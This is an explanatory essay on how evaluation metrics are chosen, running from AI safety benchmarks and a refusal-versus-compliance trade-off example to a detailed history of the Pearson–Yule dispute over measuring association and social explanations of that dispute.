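# How researchers choose evaluation metrics, and what shapes the choice for AI safety

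## What it means to choose a metric

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns observations into a number, so that people can compare or judge things. A spam filter's error rate and the correlation coefficient in statistics are both metrics. Most properties worth measuring have several metrics, which can rank the same objects differently. The British statisticians Karl Pearson and Udny Yule argued from 1900 to 1914 about how to measure the association between two attributes. AI developers today publish attack success rates (the share of attack goals achieved against a system), which depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. More data seldom settles disagreements about metrics, because people disagree about what to compute from the data.

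Why scientists and companies choose one metric over another is partly a question for the philosophy and sociology of science. AI has given the question more practical importance, because regulators have begun to rely on these metrics. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU AI Act gives standard tests a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

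### Constructs, proxies and benchmarks

A construct is the property that people want a metric to capture, such as association, translation quality or safety. Nobody can observe safety directly, so researchers measure a proxy, something observable that they expect to vary with the construct. Construct validity is how well a metric captures the construct its users claim to measure. Researchers first studied it formally in psychological testing, where traits such as personality are also hard to observe directly.

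In AI research a metric usually comes as part of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a metric for scoring systems on them. GSM8K, for example, is a well-known benchmark for large language models (the systems behind chatbots). Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are grade-school word problems, and its metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. The step from a high score to "this model can reason" relies on construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly skip that step and report the score as if it were the capability.

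For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers that introduced these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence for construct validity. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the decimals deserve little weight, but the gap between the share of papers that defined their target and the share that offered evidence of validity is too wide to be explained by coding disagreements.

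A metric can also lose validity through use. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) cites Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People who gain from a higher score find ways to raise the proxy without improving the construct it is meant to measure. Hutchinson and colleagues note that this can happen unintentionally when researchers chase the best published result. The pressure to score well can be considerable. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

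### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests two chat models on 100 harmful requests, which the models should refuse, and 100 harmless ones, which they should answer.

| | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it complied with | 2 | 8 | A |
| Harmless requests it wrongly refused | 30 | 5 | B |
| Total errors | 32 | 13 | B |
| Accuracy | 84% | 93.5% | B |
| F1 score | 0.86 | 0.93 | B |

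The F1 score combines the share of harmful requests that the model refused with the share of its refusals that were warranted. Model A scores better if the developer counts only harmful compliance, but model B scores better on every metric that combines harmful compliance with unwarranted refusals.

Now let one harmful compliance count as *w* wrongful refusals. The cost of A's errors is 2*w* + 30 and the cost of B's is 8*w* + 5. A is better when

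2*w* + 30 < 8*w* + 5, that is, when *w* > 25/6, or about 4.2.

Reporting total errors sets *w* at 1, while reporting only harmful compliance makes *w* so large that refusals no longer matter. If the harmful requests are for help with poisoning someone, most people would put *w* far above 4.2 and choose model A, but if they are mostly requests for rude jokes, B looks like the better product. Whoever picks the metric is therefore making a value judgment about *w*, knowingly or not, that the data in the table can't settle.

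Researchers who choose a metric often decide how much each type of error matters without realizing it. In a sample of 200 papers on language, vision and medical imaging, Hutchinson and colleagues found that most of the common metrics were somewhat insensitive to the type of error. Accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss the same, and F1 doesn't change if the numbers of false alarms and misses are swapped. They list the equivalence of different failures among the field's unstated assumptions.

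Philosophers call a general version of this the argument from inductive risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces it from Richard Rudner through Heather Douglas to Torsten Wilholt. A researcher who sets a threshold for accepting a result trades false positives against false negatives, and the facts alone do not determine how many more of one to accept in order to reduce the other. Wilholt adds that anyone who relies on another scientist's result also relies on that scientist having weighed the possible errors as they would have. For example, a reader who sees only that model B is "93.5% accurate" has accepted someone else's choice of *w*.

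The table also doesn't show the choice of estimand, the statistical term for the exact quantity in the population that a reported number estimates. A's 2% might estimate the failure rate over all harmful requests that ordinary users send, or over those that a determined attacker would write. Bean and colleagues point out that the items in a benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Yet only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, and only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Even if the 100 harmful requests were a random draw, two failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, and eight failures with one from about 3.5% to 15% (at 95% confidence).

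Which model is better also depends on the mix of requests. Half of the test set is harmful, but real traffic presumably has a very different mix. If one request in 100 were harmful, then out of 10,000 requests A would comply with 2 harmful ones and wrongly refuse 2,970 harmless ones, while B would comply with 8 and wrongly refuse 495. A would then be better only if *w* exceeded about 412. The models' error rates are the same as before, but the developer is now counting errors in use rather than errors on a balanced test set.

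### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a whole field comes to report total errors. An epistemic explanation is that the field had good reasons, because total errors were the better measure by standards its members share. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the classic account of such standards in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, though he was writing about theories rather than metrics. He lists five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness, meaning that it leads to new findings.

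Kuhn accepts that scientists do and should use these standards, but he argues that they do not determine a unique choice. Each standard is imprecise. Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's if one counted the circles needed to explain the rough motions of the planets (one per planet against two), but no simpler if one counted the labour of computing a planet's position on a given night, which was the work astronomers actually did. The standards also conflict, and even accuracy alone can favour different theories. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do, but the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more, and Kuhn holds that they could disagree about this without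 breaking any rule of science.

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing science to mob psychology, which he rejected as a total misunderstanding. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, interprets Kuhn's claim to mean that there are many acceptable ways to weight the five standards and no neutral way to choose among them. Some choices are still plainly wrong, such as preferring a theory that does worse on every standard. The same is true in the refusal example. A model that made more errors of both kinds would score worse at any positive *w*, so people can reasonably disagree about which model is better only when each makes fewer errors of one kind.

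Kuhn saw too many acceptable rules for combining the standards, but Okasha asks whether there are any. He treats each standard as a voter who ranks the candidates, so that he can apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. With three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet four modest conditions together: it handles every possible set of rankings, respects unanimity, compares any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, and lets no single voter dictate the result. If these conditions apply, no rule is acceptable, though it is open to dispute whether rival theories really can be ranked in every possible way. Okasha finds the most promising solution in the work of another economist, Amartya Sen, which is to give the rule more information than rankings alone. A weight such as *w* does this by using the number of errors and putting harmful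 compliance and wrongful refusal on one scale. If a developer doesn't choose a *w*, A is still ahead on one count and B on the other.

Shared standards can explain why a field rejected clearly unsuitable metrics, but they often don't explain why it chose one of the remaining metrics over the others. In a sociological explanation, the remaining causes are people's prior commitments and social interests. A prior commitment is a theory, method or goal that a researcher already holds and that makes one metric look natural. A social interest is the stake that a group, profession, class or organisation has in one outcome.

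The best-known programme of this kind is the "Strong Programme", developed by David Bloor, Barry Barnes and others. Kusch, in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, quotes its four tenets from Bloor. The symmetry principle matters most here. It requires that the same types of cause explain both true and false beliefs, or both successes and failures. Applied to metrics, it rules out the familiar history in which the winning metric won because it was good and its rival had supporters only because they were biased. If interests explain why some people backed the losing metric, the historian must also look for interests behind the winner.

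Kusch's example is Steven Shapin's 1979 study of phrenology in Edinburgh. Phrenologists thought that the mind had 27 to 35 faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that they could identify these from the shape of the skull. The doctrine appealed to a rising middle class because its list of faculties, longer than the six of traditional philosophy, made the division of labour look natural. Shapin does not present class interest as the only cause. The phrenologists also studied the brain closely and got some of its anatomy right. He uses the same style of explanation for the parts of their theory that survived and the parts that did not.

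Two of philosophers' objections to symmetry bear on metrics. Bloor argued that when two scientists face the same reality and disagree, reality is a common factor and "drops out", so the cause of the difference must lie elsewhere. Tim Lewens replied that people who disagree have often encountered different parts of the world. For example, one safety team might spend its days on reports of misuse and another on complaints about refusals, and each might arrive at its own *w* from the evidence it sees. Nick Tosh objected that a fact can help explain a true belief in it, whereas a false belief has no such fact behind it. This objection is somewhat weaker for metrics, which are neither true nor false. But the claim that one metric predicts harm better than another can be true, and if it is, its truth may be part of why people came to believe it. Symmetry is safest as a rule about where to look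 for causes, and it doesn't guarantee that interests will be among them.

A rational-choice explanation assumes that a person chooses the metric that serves them best, given what they stand to gain or lose and what they expect others to do. The gain need not be money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models by Philip Kitcher in which scientists care more about credit than truth, but a well-designed system of rewards still leads the community towards truth. So a selfish motive for choosing a metric does not show that the metric is bad.

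Expectations about others matter most in coordination, where people benefit more from a choice when others make the same one. Suppose that a new metric gives each researcher an extra benefit *a*, and that comparability with everyone else's results gives a benefit *c*. Someone who switches alone gains *a* and loses *c*, so nobody switches as long as *c* is larger than *a*, although everyone would gain *a* by switching together. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, describes a case that fits. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online. Pat Langley recalls that researchers took it up quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones, reasons unrelated to construct validity.

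### Evidence that would separate them

The three accounts can all be true of one choice, and each is easy to apply after the fact. A historian can nearly always find a group that benefited from the choice, or an economist a payoff that makes it look optimal. Published justifications do not help much, because authors will appeal to shared standards in print whatever their actual reasons.

The developer of model A might publish only the rate of harmful compliance for several reasons. It may believe that this harm outweighs everything else. Its staff may have come from computer security, where people count breaches. Or it may have noticed that A wins on this metric. The date of the decision helps to separate these explanations, because a developer that fixed the metric before seeing any scores cannot have picked it for the result. If a rival overtakes A and the developer keeps publishing the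 number, it is less likely to have chosen the metric because the result was flattering. If people with a background in security favour the same metric at companies that score badly on it, prior commitment looks like the better explanation. And if a regulator began to fine companies for wrongful refusals and the developer promptly switched to total errors, the switch would be hard to explain without incentives.

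Incentives sometimes change in this way in real cases. In the mid-1980s funders had grown wary of AI because it had promised more than it delivered. In response, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, had a government standards institute create shared speech datasets, and he graded the projects in his programme by their recognition performance on them. According to Kenneth Ward Church, quoted in *Datasets*, researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour. The order of events favours incentives as the cause of adoption, since the researchers objected before the grading was established. It is weaker evidence about why they went on to test themselves far more often than the programme asked. By then they may have found the scores useful for their own work, which is an epistemic reason.

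It is harder to tell why researchers keep a metric than why they adopted it, because commitment and coordination both predict that they will keep it after the original reason for it has gone. The handwritten-digit benchmark MNIST once had a test set of 60,000 images, but a version with 10,000 became standard, and the other 50,000 went unused until researchers identified them again decades later. Precision cannot explain this convention, since a larger test set gives a more precise estimate, but convenience and comparability could. To tell commitment from coordination, it would help to know what researchers compute when no outsider will see the result. Researchers who report the standard number in public but use a different one in private are coordinating, while those who use the standard number in both places may well believe in it.

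## Pearson and Yule on measuring association, 1900 to 1914

Karl Pearson and Udny Yule disagreed about how to measure association between yes-or-no attributes, such as vaccination and recovery among smallpox patients. The data for two such attributes fit in a four-cell table.

Yule started out as Pearson's assistant. He joined him at University College London in 1893 and left for a better-paid post in 1899, according to Droesbeke and Tassi's *George Udny Yule ou comment (ne pas) parler de corrélation* (1990). Both men worked on the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the relationship between two measured quantities, such as the heights of fathers and sons, follows a straight line. Pearson derived his results by assuming that the quantities follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. In January 1896 Yule suggested to him that it was enough to assume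 a straight-line relationship. Pearson rejected this, partly because he thought it made no sense in biology. They disagreed about the normal distribution again when they turned to attributes that nobody had measured on a scale.

Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, used smallpox records to show why the obvious measures would not do. He took an epidemic in Sheffield, another in Leicester and the cases at two London hospitals, and asked where vaccination and recovery went together most closely. He tried three simple indices:

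| | Sheffield | Leicester | London hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate of the vaccinated minus that of the unvaccinated | 0.448 | 0.110 | 0.358 |
| Share vaccinated among the recovered minus share among the dead | 0.512 | 0.491 | 0.466 |
| Vaccinated recoveries beyond the number expected by chance, as a share of all patients | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

The three places rank in a different order on each index, partly because the Leicester epidemic was mild. Since 88% of unvaccinated patients there recovered, the first index could not have exceeded 0.12 even if every vaccinated patient had lived.

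Yule therefore wanted a more complex coefficient. He said any such coefficient should be zero when the attributes are independent, stay between −1 and 1, and rise with the association when the row and column totals stay the same. Many formulas meet these conditions, and he thought the choice among them had to depend on things like ease of calculation, clarity of meaning and algebraic convenience.

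### The four coefficients

Label the cells as follows.

| | Recovered | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | *a* | *b* |
| Unvaccinated | *c* | *d* |

If both groups recovered at the same rate, *ad* would equal *bc*. Three of the four coefficients in the dispute are short formulas that compare these two products:

- Q = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)
- Y = (√(*ad*) − √(*bc*)) / (√(*ad*) + √(*bc*))
- phi = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

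Yule introduced Q, his "coefficient of association", in 1900 and named it after the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet. He added Y, the "coefficient of colligation", in 1912. Both depend only on the odds ratio *ad*/*bc*, so they always rank tables in the same order. Y is easier to interpret because it is the difference in recovery rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated patients after the rows and columns are rescaled so that half of all patients are vaccinated and half recover.

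Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient. If we score vaccination and recovery as 1 when present and 0 when absent, Pearson's usual formula gives phi. Pearson and Yule took years to notice this. By Yule's account, each printed the formula in 1900 as the correlation between certain sampling errors, without seeing that it was also the correlation between the attributes. The anthropologist Franz Boas pointed this out in 1909, and Pearson rebuked him for it. In 1911 Pearson's pupil David Heron still classed phi among methods that could never give correct results.

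Pearson's own coefficient, also from 1900, has no short formula. Statisticians now call it the tetrachoric correlation. It estimates the correlation between two hidden variables behind the attributes. For smallpox, Pearson labelled them "degree of effective vaccination" and "strength to resist small-pox when incurred". In an imaginary group of 200 patients, 90 of the 100 vaccinated patients recover and 10 die, while 50 of the 100 unvaccinated patients recover and 50 die. The calculation has three steps.

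1. Assume that the two hidden variables are jointly normal. A single number *r*, their correlation, then describes the whole relationship between them.
2. Place the cut points from the row and column totals. Half of the patients are vaccinated, so the cut on the first variable lies at its mean. Of the 200 patients 140, or 70%, recovered, so the cut on the second lies 0.52 standard deviations below its mean.
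3. Solve for the *r* that reproduces the cells. With *r* = 0, 35% of all patients would be both vaccinated and recovered (0.5 × 0.7), but the actual share is 45%. Setting *r* at 0.5 gives 42.2% and setting it at 0.8 gives 47.1%. The value that gives 45% is about 0.68. The other three cells then come out right too, because the totals determine them.

Pearson calculated *r* from a long series. Yule reported that four terms of the series might be enough in a favourable case, while twelve might barely be enough in a bad one. He thought the work was practically impossible without a calculating machine.

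Now compare these patients (table 1) with 200 others who caught a milder form of the disease (table 2).

| | Table 1 | Table 2 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated: recovered, died | 90, 10 | 99, 1 | |
| Unvaccinated: recovered, died | 50, 50 | 90, 10 | |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.83 | Table 2 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.54 | Table 2 |
| Phi | 0.44 | 0.20 | Table 1 |
| Tetrachoric | 0.68 | 0.56 | Table 1 |

Vaccination lowers the death rate from 50% to 10% in table 1 and from 10% to 1% in table 2. The relative reduction is larger in table 2 (90% against 80%), but the absolute reduction is larger in table 1 (40 deaths per 100 patients against 9). Q and Y rise with the odds ratio, which is 9 in table 1 and 11 in table 2, so they are higher for table 2. Phi depends heavily on the absolute reduction and is higher for table 1. The tetrachoric coefficient is also higher for table 1, roughly because an increase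 in survival from 50% to 90% covers 1.28 standard deviations of a normal curve, while an increase from 90% to 99% covers 1.04.

### Yule's objections to hidden variables

Yule thought that Pearson's assumption of a hidden variable did not fit attributes such as vaccination and death. Smallpox victims, he wrote, "are all equally dead", and no unvaccinated person is more unvaccinated than another. He held that phi already gave the true correlation for classes this distinct, so no hidden variable was needed.

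He also argued that nobody could verify the assumption from a four-cell table. Once the total is known, the table contains three independent proportions, and Pearson's model has three adjustable numbers (the two cut points and *r*). The model can therefore fit any table with no empty cells perfectly, whether or not the hidden variables are normal or even exist.

The normal assumption can be tested when a table has more than two classes per attribute. The table can be cut into four cells at different places, and if the assumption holds, every cut should give about the same *r*. Yule tried this on data that Pearson had used to study the inheritance of eye colour, with eight classes from light blue to black. For fathers and sons, 16 different cuts gave values from 0.27 to 0.58. Pearson had used one cut and published 0.55. Yule then tried the method on age, which can be measured directly. The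 correlation between the ages of husbands and wives in the 1901 census, with over five million couples, was 0.91. The tetrachoric gave 0.78 with the cut at age 20 and 0.97 with the cut at 40. Sampling error can't explain a gap of that size with so many couples.

Pearson had seen the problem himself. In his 1900 memoir he applied the same test to the heights of fathers and sons, found that the values differed by more than chance could explain, and remarked that hardly any variable had a better claim to be normally distributed than height. Yule complained that Pearson forgot this warning within weeks and published tetrachoric values as "correlations" in the same tables as ordinary ones. Yule estimated the correlation between parents' and children's eye colour at about a third, whereas Pearson had about a half. Yule's estimate is also open to question, because he treated the eight colours as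 equally spaced steps, a method he admitted "sounds rash". But the spread in Pearson's values doesn't depend on Yule's estimate, and is enough to show that a single cut was unreliable.

The assumption also has odd consequences when an attribute becomes more common, as blindness does with age. If sight were normally distributed and everyone below a fixed cutoff were blind, the whole curve would have to move down or spread out as people got older. Either way, some old people would have to be blinder than any young person. Yule called this absurd, since some young people cannot see at all.

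Yule argued for Q and Y because they are stable in a different way. A hospital might try a new remedy on a few patients at first and later on nearly all of them, while the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients stay the same. Yule thought that the coefficient should then stay the same too, since the number of patients treated is not evidence of how well the remedy works. With the recovery rates of table 1, 90% and 50%, Q is 0.80 throughout. Phi is 0.24 when the hospital treats a tenth of its patients, 0.44 when it treats half and 0.35 when it treats nine tenths. The tetrachoric coefficient also changes. In one series of tables that Yule constructed by changing the proportions, it fell from 0.81 to 0.58 while Q stayed the same. This mattered a good deal for vaccination, because the share of vaccinated people in a town depended on how actively the authorities enforced the law.

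When Yule read his paper to the Royal Statistical Society, the epidemiologist Major Greenwood told him that he had been a little unfair to Pearson. Greenwood said that smallpox cases ranged from a sparse rash to a confluent one, and that the numbers in each grade looked like part of a bell curve. Vaccinations, he added, also differed in how well they had worked. Yule replied that death depended on the strength of both the attack and the patient, and that most patients without a vaccination scar had never been vaccinated.

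Greenwood's point has some force. Although the dead are all equally dead, illness could still vary in severity, with death at the far end of the scale, and a doctor might well want to know how vaccination relates to severity. But Yule was right that the four counts provide no evidence about the shape of that scale. A tetrachoric correlation for vaccination and death describes a relationship between two variables that nobody has observed.

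### Pearson's objections to Q

In 1900 Pearson praised the "extreme elegance and simplicity" of Q, though he recommended other formulas that came closer to the correlation. But in 1912 he wrote in *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates* that Q had never had more than "formal logical interest" and that reviving it would hold back modern statistics. He apologised in a footnote for speaking so strongly about the work of "an old pupil and colleague".

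He thought Q's main fault was that its value changes with the point of division. Suppose that two traits really are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.50, and that a researcher records only whether each person is above or below some cut on each trait. The four coefficients then have the following values.

| Where the researcher cuts both traits | Q | Y | Phi | Tetrachoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
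| At the median | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| At the top 5% | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Only the tetrachoric coefficient stays the same when the cutoff moves along a normally distributed scale. If one researcher counts anyone above average height as tall and another counts only the tallest twentieth, they will get different values of Q from the same families, and the difference has nothing to do with heredity. In the hospital example, Q stays the same and the tetrachoric changes, because the proportions change but the recovery rates do not. No coefficient could satisfy both Pearson and Yule, because the same table would need a different value for each kind of change.

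Real data support Pearson where the traits are close to normal. E. C. Snow, another statistician in the discussion of Yule's paper, compared the coefficients on Pearson's table of fathers' and sons' heights, for which the full measurements give a correlation of 0.52. Six different ways of cutting the table into four cells gave tetrachoric values from 0.52 to 0.59, while Q ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 and Y from 0.36 to 0.42. Yule fairly answered that he had never offered Q or Y as approximations to the correlation, but a researcher who had only the four counts and wanted the correlation would have done better with Pearson's method here.

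Pearson's second complaint was that Q reaches 1 too easily, because one empty cell is enough. In his example, he took 1,000 cases of two unrelated traits and divided them so near the extremes that the cells held 23, 971, 0 and 6, which gives a Q of 1. When he divided the same data at the means, each cell held 250 and Q was 0. He took this as proof that moving the dividing lines alone could change Q from showing no association to showing perfect association.

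Pearson's example is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that Q is unreliable when counts are small. If two traits are unrelated in the whole population, Q for that population is 0 wherever one cuts. Pearson's cut left an expected count of only about 0.14 in the empty cell, so a zero there was the most likely result. According to Yule, Pearson's own tetrachoric coefficient also becomes 1 when *b* or *c* is zero, so the same complaint applies to it, though not to phi.

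Greenwood made the point about small counts more carefully. If 2 of 50 unvaccinated people die and none of 100 vaccinated people do, then Q, Y and the tetrachoric all equal 1, but he calculated that such a difference would arise about one time in ten if vaccination had no effect. Yule replied that a coefficient should measure the size of an association, and that the probability that it arose by chance was a separate matter. Statisticians still make this distinction. Yule's reply was incomplete, however, because his formula for the standard error of Q, the usual measure of its uncertainty, gives zero whenever a cell is empty, so a reader who relied on it would have thought the result certain.

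Pearson also had a more philosophical reason to object to a coefficient of 1. He imagined 1,000 mothers, of whom 750 had paid work both before and after the birth of a child and 250 had none at either time. Q is 1 for this table, although some of the mothers had moved from factory jobs to cleaning jobs or work at home. Pearson thought perfect association should mean that each kind of job before the birth went with just one kind after it, and a table with two classes cannot show that. He preferred a "coefficient of contingency", which gives 0.71 for this table and 0.76 once the kinds of work are listed separately. He acknowledged that the tetrachoric also gives 1 here, but added that no trained statistician would use it on such a table.

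Pearson's third complaint was that readers could not compare Q with ordinary correlations. For 2,081 smallpox patients he found a Q of 0.80, a phi of 0.29 and a tetrachoric correlation of 0.60. Someone used to correlations would read 0.80 as very strong and 0.29 as rather weak. This mattered to Pearson because he wanted to compare the inheritance of eye colour or temper with that of height, a project that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie later connected with his eugenics. He was right that Q doesn't allow this comparison, but the tetrachoric correlation allows it only where the assumption of normality holds, and Yule had shown that it did not hold for eye colour.

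By this time Pearson was looking for a measure that needed no assumption about the distribution of the attributes, and the memoir of 1912 proposes one. The statistician first uses Pearson's chi-squared test to work out how improbable the table would be if the attributes were independent. This probability is often too small to grasp, with dozens of zeros after the decimal point, so the statistician looks up which correlation coefficient would be equally improbable in unrelated data and reports that instead. For the smallpox table, the result is 0.67. Pearson chose the scale so that the results would be close to the tetrachoric coefficient for data that really were normal. The correlation of normal variables was therefore still his standard of comparison, although the calculation no longer assumed normality.

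### The quarrel of 1913

Heron had attacked Q in 1911, saying that Yule "failed to apply the most obvious test" of checking whether Q agreed with the correlation coefficient on the same data. Yule answered that one might as well call the geometric mean invalid because it differs from the arithmetic mean. He thought that different measures of association, like different averages, have different uses.

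Yule added that the choice of coefficient often made little difference to the conclusion. Heron had rejected his finding that physical and mental defects went together more closely in schoolgirls than in schoolboys. When Yule recalculated 12 comparisons, Q was higher for girls in all 12, the tetrachoric coefficient in 11 and phi in 9. All three coefficients support the broad result, though the support from phi is weaker.

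Pearson and Heron replied in 1913 with the 143-page *On Theories of Association*. According to Droesbeke and Tassi, Pearson and Heron warned that Yule's views would do irreparable damage to modern statistical theory if statisticians accepted them. They wrote that his methods were "in no case based on a reasoned theory" and had the "dangerous fascination" of being easy to use, so that people without proper training would apply them to all sorts of problems. They also objected to his treating eye colours as equally spaced and calling the result a correlation. The tone was personal, with 71 references to "Mr Yule" in the first ten pages by Droesbeke and Tassi's count, though Droesbeke and Tassi grant that some of the arguments were sound.

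The charge that Q was arbitrary is one of the stronger ones. Yule himself said that he had not derived Q but had written down a formula that met his conditions, and he could find no readily understood meaning for its denominator. Y is less open to the charge because it is a difference between two recovery rates, but the rates are for an imaginary hospital where half of all patients are vaccinated and half of all patients die. The economist Francis Edgeworth, who admired the construction, said that he needed more time to decide whether it was "a useful convention or a profound truth".

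Pearson and Heron's argument was weaker when they treated the tetrachoric coefficient as the alternative with a theory behind it. Yule readily said that the mathematics was impressive, but the theory concerned normal variables, and it failed on several of the tables where he could test it.

### What came after

Neither side won outright, and each coefficient, or a close relative of it, is still used where the property its inventor cared about is useful. Medical researchers rarely report Q, but they often use the odds ratio on which it is based. One reason is Yule's hospital argument. The odds ratio is unaffected by the artificial proportions in a study that deliberately recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Psychologists use tetrachoric correlations to analyse tests whose answers are simply right or wrong, because they often have grounds to think that a graded ability underlies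 the answers. Phi is still the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables, and machine learning researchers use it to score classifiers under the name Matthews correlation coefficient.

The American statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal took up the question in a series of papers that began in 1954 with *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*. They advised researchers to choose a measure whose value has a definite meaning for the problem at hand, such as how much one attribute helps to predict the other. Their measure lambda is the share of errors in predicting one attribute that a person avoids by knowing the other.

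In table 1, guessing that every patient recovered produces 60 errors. Knowing who was vaccinated doesn't reduce them, because recovery is at least as good a guess as death in both groups, so lambda is 0. It is also 0 in table 2. When guessing who was vaccinated instead, knowing who died reduces the errors from 100 to 60 in table 1 and from 100 to 91 in table 2, so lambda is 0.40 and 0.09. A measure can thus have a clear meaning and still be useless for some purposes, as lambda for recovery would be for deciding whether to keep vaccinating people.

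Goodman and Kruskal also proposed a measure called gamma, for attributes with ordered classes. In a four-cell table gamma is identical to Q, and its definition gives Q the interpretation that Yule had been unable to find. Q compares pairs of one vaccinated and one unvaccinated patient in which one recovered and the other died. In Table 1, the vaccinated patient recovered in 4,500 of these pairs (90 × 50) and the unvaccinated patient in 500 (10 × 50). These are 90% and 10% of the pairs, and the difference is Q, 0.80. The denominator of Q, *ad* + *bc*, is the total number of such pairs.

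## Did social interests decide the Pearson-Yule dispute?

Donald MacKenzie first gave the best-known social explanation of the dispute in a 1978 article, *Statistical Theory and Social Interests*. He returned to it in "The Politics of the Contingency Table", a chapter of *Statistics in Britain 1865-1930* (1981). Much of his explanation concerns eugenics, the movement to improve a population's inherited qualities by influencing who has children. The explanation has four steps.

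1. Pearson wanted to compare the inheritance of attributes such as eye colour with that of measured traits such as height. He therefore needed a coefficient for attributes that he could read as an ordinary correlation.
2. Eugenics sustained this research, because eugenists had to know how strongly people inherit the qualities they hoped to encourage.
3. Eugenics appealed to the professional middle class, to which Pearson belonged, because it suited that class's interests.
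4. Yule used statistics on a variety of practical problems and had no such programme, so he had no need to assume a hidden normal variable behind vaccination or death.

MacKenzie calls Pearson's need for a comparable coefficient a cognitive interest, meaning the goal that people build a body of theory to serve and that shapes their judgments within it. He explains Yule's choice in the same way, as the symmetry principle requires.

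The steps in MacKenzie's argument answer different questions. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, argues that to explain something is to show why it happened rather than something else. He illustrates this with an old joke in which a prison priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers, "That's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton didn't live honestly, but Sutton explained why he didn't rob grocery stores. Similarly, Pearson's need for comparable numbers might explain why he used the tetrachoric coefficient rather than Q. Eugenics might explain why he studied heredity rather than the stresses in bridges, which he had worked on as a young man. Class might explain why professionals supported eugenics rather than some other reform. MacKenzie could be right about one of these explanations and wrong about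 the others.

### Why Pearson wanted a correlation

Pearson's 1903 lecture on the inheritance of mental and moral characters is good evidence for MacKenzie. Teachers had sorted brothers and sisters into classes for traits such as temper, vivacity and ability, and Pearson turned their judgments into tetrachoric correlations. These averaged about 0.5, roughly what he had found for height and other bodily measurements. He concluded that people inherit mind and body in the same way and to the same degree. He could not have drawn this conclusion so directly with another coefficient. With classes divided at the median, the mental traits would have looked less hereditary than height on phi and more hereditary on Q.

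Pearson's attachment to the normal distribution would be a simpler explanation, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. He refused to drop the distribution in 1896, when Yule suggested doing so. Yet Magnello, in *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, points out that he also spent much of the 1890s attacking the belief that all data must follow the normal curve, and that he differed from his mentor Francis Galton on this. The stronger evidence is from 1912, when Pearson designed a new coefficient that gave up the normal curve but kept the comparison with correlations, as we would expect from MacKenzie's account.

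Pearson's research on heredity explains why he wanted a tool like the tetrachoric correlation better than it explains why he applied it so widely. The statistician Joakim Ekström reproduces one of the medical examples in Pearson's 1900 memoir. Of 462 diphtheria patients who received antitoxin, 319 recovered, compared with 177 of 466 who did not receive it. Phi is about 0.3 and the tetrachoric correlation about 0.5. A doctor deciding whether to use the antitoxin had no obvious reason to compare its effect with the resemblance between fathers and sons. Perhaps Pearson preferred one general method for all his tables, or had got used to thinking in correlations.

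Yule's work had included studies of poverty and poor relief, where he seldom needed to compare a four-cell table with a correlation for height. His textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, first published in 1911, treats coefficients of association only briefly. He explains that the subject is still in dispute, and that with only four cells the need for a summary coefficient is "not so often nor so keenly felt". A reader can compare the two recovery rates directly. The need is greater in a table with 25 cells or more. This is direct evidence that Yule felt less need for a coefficient than Pearson did, and it comes from a book for students rather than a polemic.

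MacKenzie's contrast between the two men is slightly too simple. Yule had a practical need of his own, to compare towns or hospitals that had vaccinated different shares of their patients, and Q met it where the tetrachoric coefficient did not. He also knew the data on heredity well. The reading list in *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* includes his 1906 study of how an observer's bias distorts statistics of "ill-defined qualities". His finding that the tetrachoric value for eye colour depended on the cut was a problem for anyone who wanted to measure inheritance, eugenist or not. Yule's goals may explain why he looked for such faults, but the data did show them.

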